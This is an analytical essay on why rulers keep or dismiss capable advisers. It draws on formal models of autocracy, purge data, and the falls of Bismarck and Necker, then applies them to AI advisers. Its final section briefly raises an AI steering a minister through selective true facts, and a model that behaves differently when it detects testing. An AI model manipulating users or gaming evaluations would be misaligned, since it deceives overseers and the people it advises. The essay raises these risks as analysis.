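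The vizier Egorov and Sonin describe can betray the ruler without an army or following, by leaving a gate open or keeping quiet about a plot. But he must hold a position important enough for an enemy to bribe him, and it is his skill at judging plots that makes him risky. A brilliant engineer with no sense of politics would therefore be as safe to employ as a dull vizier. They treat competence as one quality, which is reasonable for a spymaster or a chief minister but less so for a specialist.

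Knowing more than the ruler does not guarantee influence over him. In *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) modelled regimes in which better-informed subordinates cannot stop a ruler from making disastrous decisions.

### A job with the next ruler

An able subordinate may also be less loyal because he has less to lose. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) modelled a dictator who repeatedly chooses between a competent and an incompetent subordinate. The subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and decides how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, his successor may hire the subordinate.

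For example, if an able minister's post is worth 100 to him and the dictator's successor would rehire him 60% of the time, he can expect to lose 40 when the dictator falls. A mediocre minister in the same post, with a 10% chance of being rehired, can expect to lose 90, so he has more than twice as much reason to protect the dictator.

In Zakharov's model, dictators who care more about economic results hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Those who give more weight to the future choose incompetent subordinates more often. This may help explain why long-lasting dictators do not have better economic records than short-lived ones, even though they have more time to learn the job.

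The French diplomat Talleyrand, Napoleon's foreign minister until 1807, fits this account well. Napoleon still took him to Erfurt the following year to meet the Russian tsar, and Talleyrand secretly encouraged the tsar to resist Napoleon. When Napoleon fell in 1814, the restored king, Louis XVIII, made Talleyrand foreign minister because he needed someone who could negotiate with the victors. Martin Bormann, by contrast, was a capable administrator, but no government that replaced Hitler's would have employed him, and he stayed until the end. In both cases, the prospect of another job mattered more than ability, though the two often go together.

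Zakharov's argument applies only to advisers whose best alternative is the same job under the ruler's rival. It does not apply to Skelton's option of leaving to run a university in 1930, because Bennett's fall would not have made that job any better.

### When the vizier can take the throne

In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja drop the outside enemy and assume that the agent the ruler relies on may overthrow him. The paper's abstract appears in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026). In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes two other differences from Egorov and Sonin. The ruler may decide to have no vizier, and a vizier who wins the throne must then decide whether to hire one.

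No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his deputy, so it lasts only while both prefer it to the alternatives. For the deputy, the alternative is often a coup. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) points out that a dictator may treat a resignation as a betrayal and punish it with prison or death. An able deputy brings in more income for the ruler but also has a better chance of overthrowing the ruler. The throne is also worth more to an able deputy because he would be better at keeping it.

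The full model runs over many periods, but this example uses one round with invented numbers. The throne is worth 100, and an agent whose coup fails gets nothing. To keep an agent content, the ruler must pay him 100 multiplied by his chance of success. The last three columns show the value of the agent's work minus that payment. Every agent's chance doubles against a weak ruler and halves against a strong one.

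| Agent | Value of work | Chance against an average ruler | Average ruler's gain | Weak ruler's gain | Strong ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 15 | 10% | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Middling | 50 | 30% | 20 | −10 | 35 |
| Brilliant | 58 | 40% | 18 | −22 | 38 |

The weak ruler is worse off with any adviser than with none, so he rules alone. Gehlbach names this outcome after Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man and was often his own defence minister. Doubling the value of the throne would have the same effect as doubling the chance of a coup, so rulers with a lot of easy income also tend to rule alone.

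The average ruler chooses a middling agent. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's long-serving deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, whom Trotsky dismissed as "mediocrity personified". Gehlbach thinks this description was unfair, though he agrees that Molotov was not Trotsky's equal.

A strong ruler can risk employing a brilliant agent. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who succeeded him as president. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptional because they need both an able ruler and an able deputy who happens to be available.

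These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Gehlbach chose them to fit. Later events complicate two of them. Stalin took the foreign ministry from Molotov in 1949, had Molotov's wife arrested, and denounced him in 1952, so being less than brilliant did not keep Molotov safe. Atatürk replaced İnönü as prime minister in 1937 after they quarrelled, and İnönü did not resist. The model also assumes that the ruler can tell how able his agent is, but Zinoviev and Kamenev wrongly thought they could use Stalin.

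If an adviser's skill would be no help in a coup, his chance of carrying one out is zero, so the ruler need not pay him extra to stay loyal and should hire the best person available. In the table, the brilliant agent would then be worth the full 58 to any of the rulers, even the weak one.

#### Rivals without soldiers

An adviser's skill can still threaten a leader when someone else can give the adviser the leader's job. *A Model of Selection and Policy Concerns* (Delgado-Vega and Shaver, 2025) describes a leader who proposes a project and a deputy who either helps with it or sabotages it. A committee, such as a company's board, watches the result and picks whichever of the two it thinks is better.

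The leader does worst when the committee that could replace her thinks her deputy is about as good as she is. Any failure would then give him her job, so he sabotages the project. She does best with a mediocre deputy, whom the committee would choose only after a resounding failure. A failure looks worse for her if he was helping, because nobody can blame him for it, so he helps and hopes that she fails anyway. A hopeless deputy has no chance of promotion whether he helps or not, so she can't use his ambition to get his help with a project he dislikes.

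Their example is the American retailer Home Depot, where Robert Nardelli lost his job as chief executive amid criticism of the company's slow growth. His replacement was Frank Blake, a protégé who had helped carry out his strategy. Most kings had less reason to fear being replaced by an adviser, because no board could give the crown to a minister. A prime minister whose party can choose another leader faces much the same risk as Nardelli did.

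### What seven emperors did with their generals

Founding emperors won their thrones with the help of capable soldiers and then had to decide what to do with them. Wong and Chan (2021), in *Determinants of political purges in autocracies*, compiled biographical data on the subordinates of seven Chinese dynastic founders. They used competing-risks models, which estimate the chance of one fate, such as execution, while accounting for others that would rule it out, such as natural death.

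Officers with long battle records ran a lower risk of execution, while those who held commands ran a higher one, most of all if they were already well known before the dynasty began. These opposite effects are striking because battle experience and command usually come together in a military career. The number of battles is a rough measure of how useful an officer was, while command gave him soldiers who might follow him against the throne. But the emperors may have been rewarding loyalty rather than skill, since an officer who had fought in many battles had also repeatedly risked his life for them.

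Purges became more common towards the end of an emperor's life, and Wong and Chan infer that the founders were worried about their heirs. The first Ming emperor, for example, lost his eldest son in 1392 and named a grandson in his mid-teens as heir. The next year he executed Lan Yu, one of his best generals, in a purge that killed about 15,000 people. The old emperor could control a general that capable, but Lan Yu might have been too strong for the boy.

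The emperors' blood relatives were also more likely to be purged, though they usually lost only their titles. Even an incompetent prince had a claim to the throne, so fear of ability cannot explain why emperors singled out their relatives.

### Founders and latecomers in modern dictatorships

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) supports the same conclusion with a comparison of 572 members of the ruling bodies of 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. These bodies included the Soviet Politburo, military juntas in Chile and Ghana, and Hitler's cabinet. The study counted officials as purged only if the dictator expelled them from the ruling body and every other leadership post, so it excluded demotions and resignations.

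Goldring and Matthews compared people who belonged to the ruling body when the regime began with people who joined later.

| | Founding members | Later arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 (31.7%) | 45 (10.5%) |
| Then imprisoned | 23 | 8 |
| Then exiled | 9 | 1 |
| Then executed | 2 | 20 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |

Dictators purged founding members three times as often as non-founders. After controlling for age, length of service, military background and type of regime, Goldring and Matthews estimate that being a founding member raised the probability of a purge by between 10 and about 20 percentage points, depending on the model. They had not chosen the regimes at random, and the Soviet Union supplied 160 of the 572 people, but the result held when they dropped each regime in turn.

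Founding members had more power of their own than later arrivals did. They had bargained for their posts when the dictator still needed their support, and they had filled new ministries with people who owed them their jobs. They had plotted or fought alongside one another, so they knew whom to trust. Later arrivals mostly got their posts from the dictator and took over departments that somebody else had staffed.

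This kind of power could make an official dangerous even after he lost his post. In the 1970s, Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled Nito Alves, a hard-line minister, from the party's Politburo but left him free. Alves attempted a coup, and his men killed seven senior hostages before it failed. Neto then had him executed. Henry VIII faced no such revolt when he dismissed Cardinal Wolsey, because nobody was willing to fight for Wolsey.

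Dictators executed 4.7% of all later arrivals and only 1.4% of founding members, so officials with nothing but the dictator's favour may have been in more danger. Goldring and Matthews think dictators avoided making martyrs of men with followers. But they counted only punishments within three years of an official leaving the ruling body. Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot between 1936 and 1938, at least eight years after each had lost his seat on the Politburo. Adding those three would raise the founders' figure to 3.4%, so much of the difference may come from the counting rule.

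#### Did soldiers face more danger?

Wong and Chan found military experience a strong predictor of purges, but Goldring and Matthews found no significant effect of a military or security background. The two studies measured different things. Goldring and Matthews recorded whether a person's last major post before joining the ruling body was in the military or security services, which does not show whether he still had troops who would obey him. Civilians in a modern ruling party can also have large followings. Goldring and Matthews doubt that findings from imperial China apply to modern regimes.

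Power can also protect an official for a while. In earlier research that Goldring and Matthews cite, Jun Koga Sudduth found that dictators are more likely to purge military leaders when retaliation is less likely. Sudduth's later *Purging Militaries* (2021) presents a dataset of 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005, and describes many autocrats as repeatedly purging strong officers. An officer's strength therefore gives the ruler a reason to remove him, but the ruler may have to wait until it is safe. Tiberius made it safe to arrest Sejanus by first secretly giving Sejanus's command to Macro.

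### What the counts leave out

Neither Wong and Chan nor Goldring and Matthews measured how good anyone's advice was. Founding members may have been more capable than later arrivals, since they had succeeded in seizing power. If so, some of the extra purges could have been a response to ability. Most of the people in both studies also commanded an army, ran a ministry or had a place in a ruling party, so few of them resemble an adviser like Skelton or Hankey.

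A purge is also much rarer and harsher than a dismissal. Nobody went to prison when Atatürk replaced İnönü or when King stopped listening to Loring Christie. Counts of purges leave out any able adviser who was safe from execution but lost his job because the ruler found him tiresome.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns people whom rulers never appointed. Suppose a ruler rejects 60 of 100 able candidates because their ability makes him distrust them. He appoints the other 40, along with 40 mediocre men, and later purges four from each group. A historian comparing the two groups would find that ability made no difference to an official's safety. But ability had kept 60 people out of office, and most of them would have left no trace in the court's records.

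All three models of dictators and their deputies predict this kind of selection, so finding no strong link between skill and purges would not refute them. A better test would need lists of candidates as well as office-holders, with some measure of their ability from before the ruler chose. Examination results could provide that measure for some Chinese officials, though they reflect learning better than political judgement.

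### Three able men at one court

Three subordinates of Liu Bang, who founded the Han dynasty in 202 BCE, allow a closer comparison. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, Liu Bang credited his victory to them and said that each surpassed him: Zhang Liang in planning strategy, Xiao He in governing the home territory and supplying the army, and Han Xin in commanding troops in the field. Since he openly acknowledged the skill of all three, differences in recognised skill can hardly explain why he treated them so differently.

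Han Xin had been a king with a large army. Liu Bang took away his kingdom within a year of becoming emperor, and in 196 BCE the empress had him killed on a charge of plotting rebellion. Zhang Liang never had an army of his own. He asked for a smaller reward than the emperor offered, largely withdrew from public life and died of natural causes.

Xiao He remained chief minister until his death in 193 BCE, but his popularity put him in danger. While Emperor Liu Bang was away fighting, he kept sending messengers to ask what Xiao He was doing. A retainer explained to Xiao He that the people around the capital loved him and the emperor was afraid he would use their support. On the retainer's advice, Xiao He forced people to sell him land cheaply so they would think less of him, and Liu Bang was delighted. Soon afterwards, Xiao He asked the emperor to let farmers use an idle royal park. Liu Bang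 accused him of courting popularity and put him in chains for a few days.

Sima Qian liked stories in which a clever retainer saves his master, and he may have embellished this one. His account is more reliable on the broad outcome, in which the general with the army died while the planner and the administrator survived. Xiao He had governed well for years before the emperor became suspicious, alarmed by the support this had won him.

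This evidence suggests that rulers reacted mainly to independent power and feared skill when it could help someone gain or use that power. Good government made Xiao He popular, and victories gave generals loyal troops. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier with good judgement can tell when treason will benefit him. The evidence is better for generals and founders than for advisers, and nobody knows how many able candidates rulers turned away.

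An adviser who has only skill should therefore be fairly safe from a frightened ruler. The ruler has reason to keep him even if a replacement would be only slightly worse, and a ruler who does not fear him has less reason to limit his authority. But if the ruler changes his mind, the adviser cannot resist, because he has no troops or followers to make dismissing him risky.

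## What the dismissals of Bismarck and Necker showed

Otto von Bismarck had better reason than most ministers to believe that no ruler could do without him. He became minister-president of Prussia in 1862, united Germany under the Prussian king by 1871, and still led both the Prussian and German governments in March 1890, when the 31-year-old emperor Wilhelm II made him resign. He never returned to government. Louis XVI of France dismissed his finance minister, Jacques Necker, in July 1789 and had to recall him five days later, although Necker had done far less for France than Bismarck did for Germany.

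### Why Wilhelm I kept giving way

Wilhelm I, the young emperor's grandfather, was thinking of abdicating when he appointed Bismarck in 1862. The Prussian parliament would not pay for his army reform, and he could find no other minister willing to govern without a legal budget. Bismarck governed without one for four years, until victory over Austria in 1866 led parliament to approve the spending retroactively. Wilhelm's wife and heir both disliked Bismarck, and the heir was close to the liberals. The king probably continued to associate losing Bismarck with a return to his position in 1862.

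Bismarck took advantage of this by offering to resign whenever he met serious resistance. In 1879 he wanted an alliance with Austria against Russia. Wilhelm thought it dishonourable, partly because the tsar was his nephew. Bismarck threatened to resign, and Wilhelm, who was 82, consented, reportedly saying that Bismarck was more necessary than he was. The next spring the council of the German states voted down a minor stamp tax. *Germany*, a newspaper item of May 1880, reports that Bismarck, who was annoyed and sleeping badly, had offered his resignation "again" and that the emperor had refused it. The council reversed its vote.

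Wilhelm could only guess how much he would lose by replacing Bismarck, and each time he gave way he passed up a chance to find out. He was also eighteen years older than Bismarck, so as long as he kept giving way he could expect never to have to replace him.

In *The Kaiser vs. Bismarck*, a posthumous volume of memoirs, Bismarck (1921) describes another, quieter method. He tried to get all the ministers to agree before they met the king, who usually yielded if he could win no votes. Bismarck remembered one exception, in 1871. The ministers wanted to bring the troops home from France quickly, but Empress Augusta wanted to see the victory parade and had not finished her cure at Baden-Baden. Wilhelm held out for days without giving his real reason. Then his doctor warned Bismarck that the king might have a stroke unless peace returned to the household. The ministers gave in, and the parade took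 place on 16 June.

#### Skill, the order of 1852 and the press fund

Wilhelm had good grounds for thinking Bismarck exceptional. He once told Bismarck that he seemed like a rider juggling five balls on horseback without ever dropping one, a remark that the British political strategist Dominic Cummings includes in a collection of quotations. Even the British prime minister Lord Salisbury, a sharp critic of Bismarck's methods, admitted after the chancellor's fall that "one misses the extraordinary penetration of the old man", according to *Bismarck and the German Empire*.

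Much less of Bismarck's power came from the order of 8 September 1852, which regulated ministers' dealings with the Prussian king. By his account, ministers had to tell the minister-president about any important new proposal before the king decided on it, so that he could add his objections. The king could still decide as he liked. *Bismarcks Entlassung*, a German account of the dismissal, adds that the order let the minister-president attend the other ministers' reports to the king. In *Bismarck's Letter of Resignation (March 18, 1890)*, Bismarck defended the rule by arguing that nobody could answer for a government's policy if each minister got separate instructions from the monarch. He also wrote that he had never needed to invoke it under the two previous emperors, because his colleagues knew they trusted him.

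That remark suits his argument, but it is believable, because a minister gains little by going behind the back of a man the king always supports. Bismarck's successors also kept the order, which suggests that it was a reasonable working rule for a head of government and not a device for protecting one man.

The press fund was a form of intrigue. After Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866, it seized the fortune of the Hanoverian royal family, the Guelphs, and Bismarck spent the income without accounting for it to parliament. Some of it paid for friendly newspapers, but nobody outside the government knew how much. *A German Sensation*, a press report of January 1893, mentions an unconfirmed allegation that ministers, newspapers and officials had received 1.75 million marks.

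Wilhelm I had relied on Bismarck for years before the fund existed, though the journalists it paid may later have made Bismarck look more necessary to the public and to Wilhelm, who read newspapers. The fund still existed in 1890, but it did not prevent Wilhelm II from dismissing him. Bismarck had even used it to rescue the father-in-law of his deputy, Karl Heinrich von Boetticher, from debt, yet Boetticher sided with the emperor against him.

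### January to March 1890

Wilhelm I died in March 1888 and his son Friedrich III in June, which brought Wilhelm II to the throne at 29. *Bismarck's fall from power (1889–1890)* (Röhl, 2014) dates his first breach with Bismarck to November 1887, when Wilhelm publicly supported the mission of an antisemitic court preacher and Bismarck reprimanded him. Wilhelm also favoured an early war against France and Russia, which Bismarck was determined to avoid.

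The new emperor was 44 years younger than Bismarck and would have to govern without him for most of his reign anyway, so dismissing him would only bring the loss forward by a few years. Bismarck's threats had been much more frightening to the previous emperor, who expected to die first.

Bismarck made things worse by staying away. From October 1889 until late January 1890 he lived on his estate at Friedrichsruh, and Wilhelm discouraged him from returning for the sessions of parliament. In the meantime other people advised the emperor, including Boetticher, the Grand Duke of Baden, Wilhelm's old tutor, a mine owner and a painter who had once worked in mining. Bismarck describes most of them with contempt, but the emperor was listening to them instead of him.

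#### The labour decrees and the anti-socialist law

They advised Wilhelm to do something for industrial workers, who had gone on strike in large numbers in 1889. He wanted to restrict Sunday work and the work of women and children. Bismarck objected that workers would lose wages, that employers would lose trade to foreign competitors, and that promises the government could not keep would help the Social Democrats.

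They also disagreed about the law of 1878 that banned socialist associations, meetings and publications. It was due to expire in the autumn of 1890, and Bismarck's government had proposed a permanent version that let the police banish agitators from their home towns. The National Liberals, whose votes he needed, would accept the law if that power was removed.

Wilhelm called his ministers together on 24 January. He wanted to give up the power of banishment and save the rest of the law. Bismarck refused to offer the concession before the full parliament had voted. If the law fell, he said, the government could wait until disorder made a harsher one possible. Wilhelm answered that he would not risk bloodshed at the start of his reign. Bismarck then repeated his old threat, saying he did not know whether he could stay if the emperor attached no value to his advice. Most of the ministers supported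 him that evening, and Wilhelm gave way, obviously annoyed. The next day parliament rejected the law.

That was the last time the threat worked. On 26 January Bismarck tried to unite the ministers against the labour decrees, as he would have done under Wilhelm I. Boetticher replied that they had to produce something to please the emperor, and most of the others kept quiet. Bismarck drafted the decrees himself in the hope of controlling them, then asked Wilhelm II to throw them into the fire. Wilhelm signed them and published them on 4 February without a minister's countersignature. Four days later Bismarck said he feared he was in the emperor's way, and Wilhelm did not contradict him.

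#### Did he want a crisis?

In the election of 20 February, the parties that supported Bismarck fell from about 220 of the 397 seats to about 130, and the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party. Bismarck proposed to confront the new parliament with a very large army bill and a harsher anti-socialist law. By Bismarck's account, Wilhelm accepted this on 25 February and shook his hand on the words "No surrender!"

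The historian Hans Delbrück (1912), in *Bismarck's Last Political Idea*, argued that Bismarck was planning a coup to deprive known Social Democrats of the vote and make everyone else vote in public, so that landowners could see how their labourers voted. Because no parliament would have passed such a law, Delbrück reconstructed a sequence in which the anti-socialist law lapsed, the socialists grew bolder, fighting broke out in the streets, and the emperor and princes imposed a new electoral system by force. The young emperor would have badly needed Bismarck during such a crisis.

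Delbrück relied mostly on what other politicians remembered Bismarck telling them. Historians were still arguing about the plan in the 1960s. Werner Pöls held that Bismarck could not have built a plan on an election defeat he did not foresee. In *The Disintegration of the Kartell and the Politics of Bismarck's Fall*, Röhl (1966) replied that Bismarck's own actions had done much to cause the defeat.

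Bismarck admits in his memoirs that he wanted to let the anti-socialist law lapse and wait for something worse, and that he recommended a general as the next Prussian minister-president because he expected repeated dissolutions of parliament and possible violence. He was therefore ready for a conflict, but it is less certain that he wanted one to keep his job. Delbrück found the idea of disenfranchising socialists in a letter of 1878, when Bismarck's position was secure, so Bismarck cannot have invented it to save himself. Still, his enemies saw how a conflict would help him. He heard later that the Grand Duke of Baden had warned Wilhelm that "the old Chancellor would be in the foreground again".

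If that was Bismarck's purpose, he was trying to make his work more valuable by creating more need for it, as a doctor might by letting an infection spread. A ruler who believes the danger is real will concede more to keep the adviser. But Bismarck could not start this conflict without Wilhelm's help, and by mid-March Wilhelm had decided on a smaller army bill that parliament would pass.

#### The last audience

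On the morning of 15 March a servant woke Bismarck with the news that the emperor would see him in half an hour. Wilhelm was angry that Bismarck had received Ludwig Windthorst, the leader of the Catholic Centre Party, without permission. Bismarck said that he had to know what the largest party in parliament wanted, and that nobody could control whom he saw in his own house. Wilhelm then complained that his ministers hardly reported to him any more because Bismarck had reminded them of the 1852 order. He told Bismarck to have the order revoked.

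Bismarck turned to Wilhelm's planned visit to Russia, which he opposed. He said he had a report of unpleasant remarks by the tsar about Wilhelm but could not bring himself to read them aloud. Wilhelm took the paper out of his hand and read it. Bismarck claims he wanted to spare the emperor's feelings, but he had brought the document to the meeting and mentioned what was in it.

Bismarck did not resign that day. He writes that he had decided to let the emperor act first, so that nobody could blame him for deserting. On 17 March a general came to say that Wilhelm insisted on revoking the order and expected Bismarck's resignation that afternoon. The historian Lynn Abrams notes that Wilhelm asked for the letter twice and was becoming impatient. Bismarck sent it on 18 March, and Wilhelm accepted it two days later.

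In his resignation letter, Bismarck attributed his departure to the 1852 order and Wilhelm's policy towards Russia. He did not mention workers or the anti-socialist law, on which the emperor's position was more popular than his own. He apparently wrote the letter to be published one day. He added that he would have asked to resign sooner if he had not thought the emperor wanted to use his experience.

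A minister who says he will resign over a policy he cannot carry out is telling the ruler something true and useful. Bismarck had offered to leave over a stamp tax, yet when Wilhelm II wanted him to go, he delayed for as long as he could. This suggests many of his earlier offers were bargaining. Wilhelm II was not deceived, and neither was Nelson Rockefeller when Robert Moses tried the same thing.

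### What Germany lost

The most definite loss was the secret treaty Bismarck had made with Russia in 1887. Each country had agreed to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria. The treaty would expire in June 1890. The Russian ambassador, Count Shuvalov, returned to Berlin in March ready to renew it and found Bismarck leaving office. Wilhelm first told Shuvalov that the talks would continue. Bismarck's successor, General Leo von Caprivi, and Foreign Office officials then advised against renewal because they thought the treaty was hard to reconcile with Germany's alliance with Austria and feared what would happen if it leaked. Caprivi reportedly said that he could keep only two balls in the air, while Bismarck could manage five.

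Russia and France agreed on a military convention in 1892 and had an alliance by early 1894. Germany now faced a possible war on two fronts, which Bismarck had worked to prevent. After 1918 many German historians saw his dismissal as the beginning of the catastrophe. Röhl, who surveys their work, calls this approach highly emotional. Bismarck himself had pushed Russia towards French lenders in 1887, when he stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. Russia and France might therefore have formed an alliance even if Germany's treaty with Russia had stayed in force.

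The treaty shows how an adviser can make a policy depend on himself. Bismarck's arrangement was valuable while he managed it but frightened his successors. He may have thought it the best policy available, but its secrecy and complexity also made it riskier to replace him.

None of this brought him back. The public did not know about the treaty until a newspaper close to Bismarck revealed it in 1896, so before then they could not demand his return over its loss. The damage also took years to appear, while the disasters he had predicted at home did not happen. The anti-socialist law lapsed on 30 September 1890 without a revolution.

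No one with power took Bismarck's side either. The army obeyed the emperor, the ministers were relieved, and the parties that used to support him had lost the election and no longer trusted him. *Hans Delbrück on Bismarck's Legacy (April 1890)* argues that Bismarck's own success had made him dispensable. The constitution worked, the alliances had calmed the fear of war, and his social policy no longer needed him. Delbrück sat in parliament for one of the defeated parties, and he wrote within weeks of the dismissal, so he could not know what would happen with Russia. But he accurately described the mood of the German public, who were moved by Bismarck's departure but carried on.

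### Jacques Necker and his creditors

Necker, a Protestant banker from Geneva, took charge of the French royal finances in 1777, a year before France joined the American War of Independence. He paid for the war mostly with loans, which raised roughly 500 million livres. Lenders trusted him because he was a successful banker and paid them on time, and he was popular with taxpayers because he imposed few new taxes. Dismissing him could therefore make the king less popular and make it harder for the government, which depended on loans, to keep borrowing.

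In February 1781 Necker published an account of the royal finances, the *Compte rendu au roi*. No French minister had done this before, and tens of thousands of people bought it. It showed revenue of about 264 million livres and spending of about 254 million, a surplus of 10 million during a war.

#### Did the accounts mislead?

The surplus covered only what Necker called ordinary revenue and expenditure. He left out most of the cost of the war, which the loans were paying for. In 1787 Charles Alexandre de Calonne, a later finance minister, told the Assembly of Notables that even the ordinary accounts for 1781 had been about 46 million livres in deficit. Calonne had to explain his own huge deficit and so had a strong motive to say that it had begun under Necker.

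The historian Robert D. Harris, who went back to the treasury papers in the 1970s, defended Necker's figures. He argued that separating ordinary from extraordinary spending was normal practice, and that the surplus showed what a lender would want to know, which was whether the crown's permanent income could cover its permanent costs, including interest on the war loans. Necker's critics reply that most readers were not lenders and took the surplus to mean that France could fight a major war at no cost, which made it harder for later ministers to ask for taxes.

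Louis XVI knew he was paying for a war and approved the publication of Necker's pamphlet, so there is little evidence that Necker deceived him. If Harris is right about the figures, Necker served the king honestly and gave the public a true but flattering account. If Calonne was right, the account was false, and part of Necker's reputation depended on it. Either way, the popularity that later protected Necker came partly from a pamphlet about his own success.

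#### Five days in July and the year that followed

Necker's reputation did not protect him at first. In May 1781, under attack at court, he asked for a seat on the royal council as a sign of confidence. Louis XVI refused, then accepted his resignation. Many people were sorry to see him go, but nobody rioted, and the government went on borrowing without him.

In August 1788 the treasury suspended some of its payments, and Louis XVI, who disliked Necker, recalled him because lenders would trust no one else. The price of government bonds rose at the news. Necker found enough money to keep the state going until the Estates-General, an elected assembly that had not met since 1614, opened in May 1789. He also bought grain abroad after a bad harvest.

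The assembly's commoners soon claimed to represent the nation. When Louis tried to overrule them on 23 June, Necker stayed away from the session, and crowds cheered him for it. That evening the king asked him to remain in office. Meanwhile Louis was moving troops towards Paris.

On Saturday 11 July, Louis ordered Necker to leave the kingdom at once and quietly. According to Necker's daughter, the writer Germaine de Staël, Necker put the letter in his pocket, told his dinner guests nothing and drove away with his wife as if for an evening outing. She adds that he wrote from Brussels to confirm that his own fortune still guaranteed a shipment of grain for Paris.

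The news reached Paris on Sunday. Crowds closed the theatres and carried a wax bust of Necker through the streets, and cavalry charged them near the Tuileries gardens. The stock exchange stayed shut on Monday while people searched the city for weapons. On Tuesday, 14 July, they stormed the Bastille, with the help of soldiers from the French Guards. Louis could no longer rely on his troops to retake the capital. He told the assembly on 15 July that he would withdraw them, and recalled Necker the next day.

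Necker's dismissal started the uprising, but the uprising grew so large because bread was more expensive than it had been for decades and Parisians took his removal as a sign that the troops were about to attack them and close the assembly. The king had also let Necker go in 1781, when there was enough bread and no army outside the city, and had suffered very little for it.

The messenger reached Necker in Basel. Necker returned to enormous crowds, and on 30 July he asked the representatives of Paris to pardon the revolution's enemies. They agreed, then withdrew the pardon within a day because the city's districts objected. In August he tried to raise a loan of 30 million livres. The assembly cut the interest rate he had proposed, and lenders subscribed less than a tenth of the money. A second loan also fell short.

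The assembly then issued paper money backed by the church property it had confiscated, so the state no longer needed a banker whom lenders trusted. Necker warned correctly in 1790 that a much larger issue would drive up prices, but the assembly ignored him. He resigned in September and hardly anyone protested, although Paris had risen against the king for dismissing him fourteen months earlier. Local officials arrested him on his way to Switzerland, and he had to wait for the assembly to let him go.

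### Whose support was it?

Bismarck's position depended on the monarch believing he was needed. He could strongly influence what Wilhelm I believed, but nothing else kept him in office when Wilhelm II disagreed. Louis XVI wanted Necker gone and dismissed him, then took him back because other people could punish the king immediately by refusing loans and taking control of Paris. For a few days in July 1789, Necker met the strict definition of an unremovable adviser, which Bismarck never met.

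Necker earned some of that support through his work. Lenders trusted him because he paid them, and Parisians trusted him because he brought in grain. An honest finance minister would want both kinds of trust, because they let the state borrow more cheaply and make panic less likely. Necker did not bribe anyone for support or fill offices with dependants. He also obeyed the order to leave quietly, so the threat to Louis came entirely from others, and a rule forbidding advisers to make threats would not have prevented it.

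But Necker's public support did not follow the quality of his service for long. It was strongest in July 1789, when he stood for resistance to the court, which had little to do with his skill as a banker. It collapsed in 1790, while he was giving sound but unwelcome advice about paper money. The crowds had supported him because they wanted protection from the king's troops, and they no longer needed him once they had it.

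Public support is therefore best treated as a separate source of power, which honest service can help to create and others can use for their own purposes. An adviser may gain it without trying if his work reaches lenders, taxpayers and people buying bread, and the ruler will then have to consider how they would react to his dismissal. He is unlikely to gain it if his work reaches only the ruler, as most of Bismarck's diplomacy did.

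## Whether the historical findings carry over to an honest AI adviser

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o resembled Necker's recall on a small scale. The company withdrew the model from its chatbot ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Many of them missed the model's warm manner more than its advice. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT about six months later.

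Nobody has tried to dismiss an AI that was making most of a government's decisions, so the claim about honest advisers has not been tested directly. The ministers' careers are useful evidence only to the extent that the sources of their power work the same way for an AI.

### From minister to model

The replacement loss for any one AI model is usually small, because several companies sell models of similar ability. Suppose a model's advice is worth 100 to a cabinet minister, the best rival's is worth 97, and the switch itself would lose another 3. The replacement loss is 100 − 97 + 3 = 6. The loss from giving up AI advice altogether would be much larger. If the minister's unaided judgement is worth 50 and going back to it would lose another 10, the loss is 100 − 50 + 10 = 60. Weber observed the same pattern among officials, whom a state could replace one at a time but could not do without.

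An assistant's knowledge of its user's affairs can make it harder to switch to another. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that reads its user's email and calendar and learns over time which appointments matter. A rival would have to learn all that again, as Skelton's successor would have had to in 1930. But a company can copy an assistant's records in seconds, which nobody could do with Skelton's memory. The difficulty of switching therefore depends largely on whether the provider lets users export their records in a usable form.

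An AI that summarises a minister's papers also controls what he sees, and Mirsky and colleagues note that it could steer him using only true facts. A minister can guard against this more easily than a king could, by asking a rival model for the best case against the advice. This check fails if everyone he consults uses the same model.

Rulers' fear of betrayal held back some able human advisers, but it should hold back an AI less. An AI has no troops, and a rival prince can't tempt it with a better post, so a user has little reason to choose a less capable one. A government has more to fear from the company that runs the model, from a foreign state that can put pressure on the company, or from an unnoticed flaw in training. A long honest record is weak evidence against such a flaw, for the reason described in Sobel's model. Developers can at least test a model on thousands of invented wars,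 which no king could do with a minister, though a model that could tell the tests from real use might behave differently during testing.

When Skelton died and Hankey retired, their governments had to find out how well they could manage without them. Providers retire AI models much sooner than ministers retire, but normally have a successor ready the same day, so the user doesn't have to manage without an adviser. A provider can also withdraw a model from a customer who wants to keep it. That limits the model's influence over the customer, but it also lets the provider put pressure on the customer by threatening withdrawal, without the model having to make the threat itself.

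The largest difference is that each minister served one ruler at a time, while a single model can advise millions of people. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, imagine AIs as the closest advisers of leaders such as Churchill and Gorbachev, and argue that even modest effects could add up to an enormous one over hundreds of millions of interactions. If a model changed one decision in every thousand conversations, it would change 300,000 decisions over 300 million conversations, probably many of them in the same direction.

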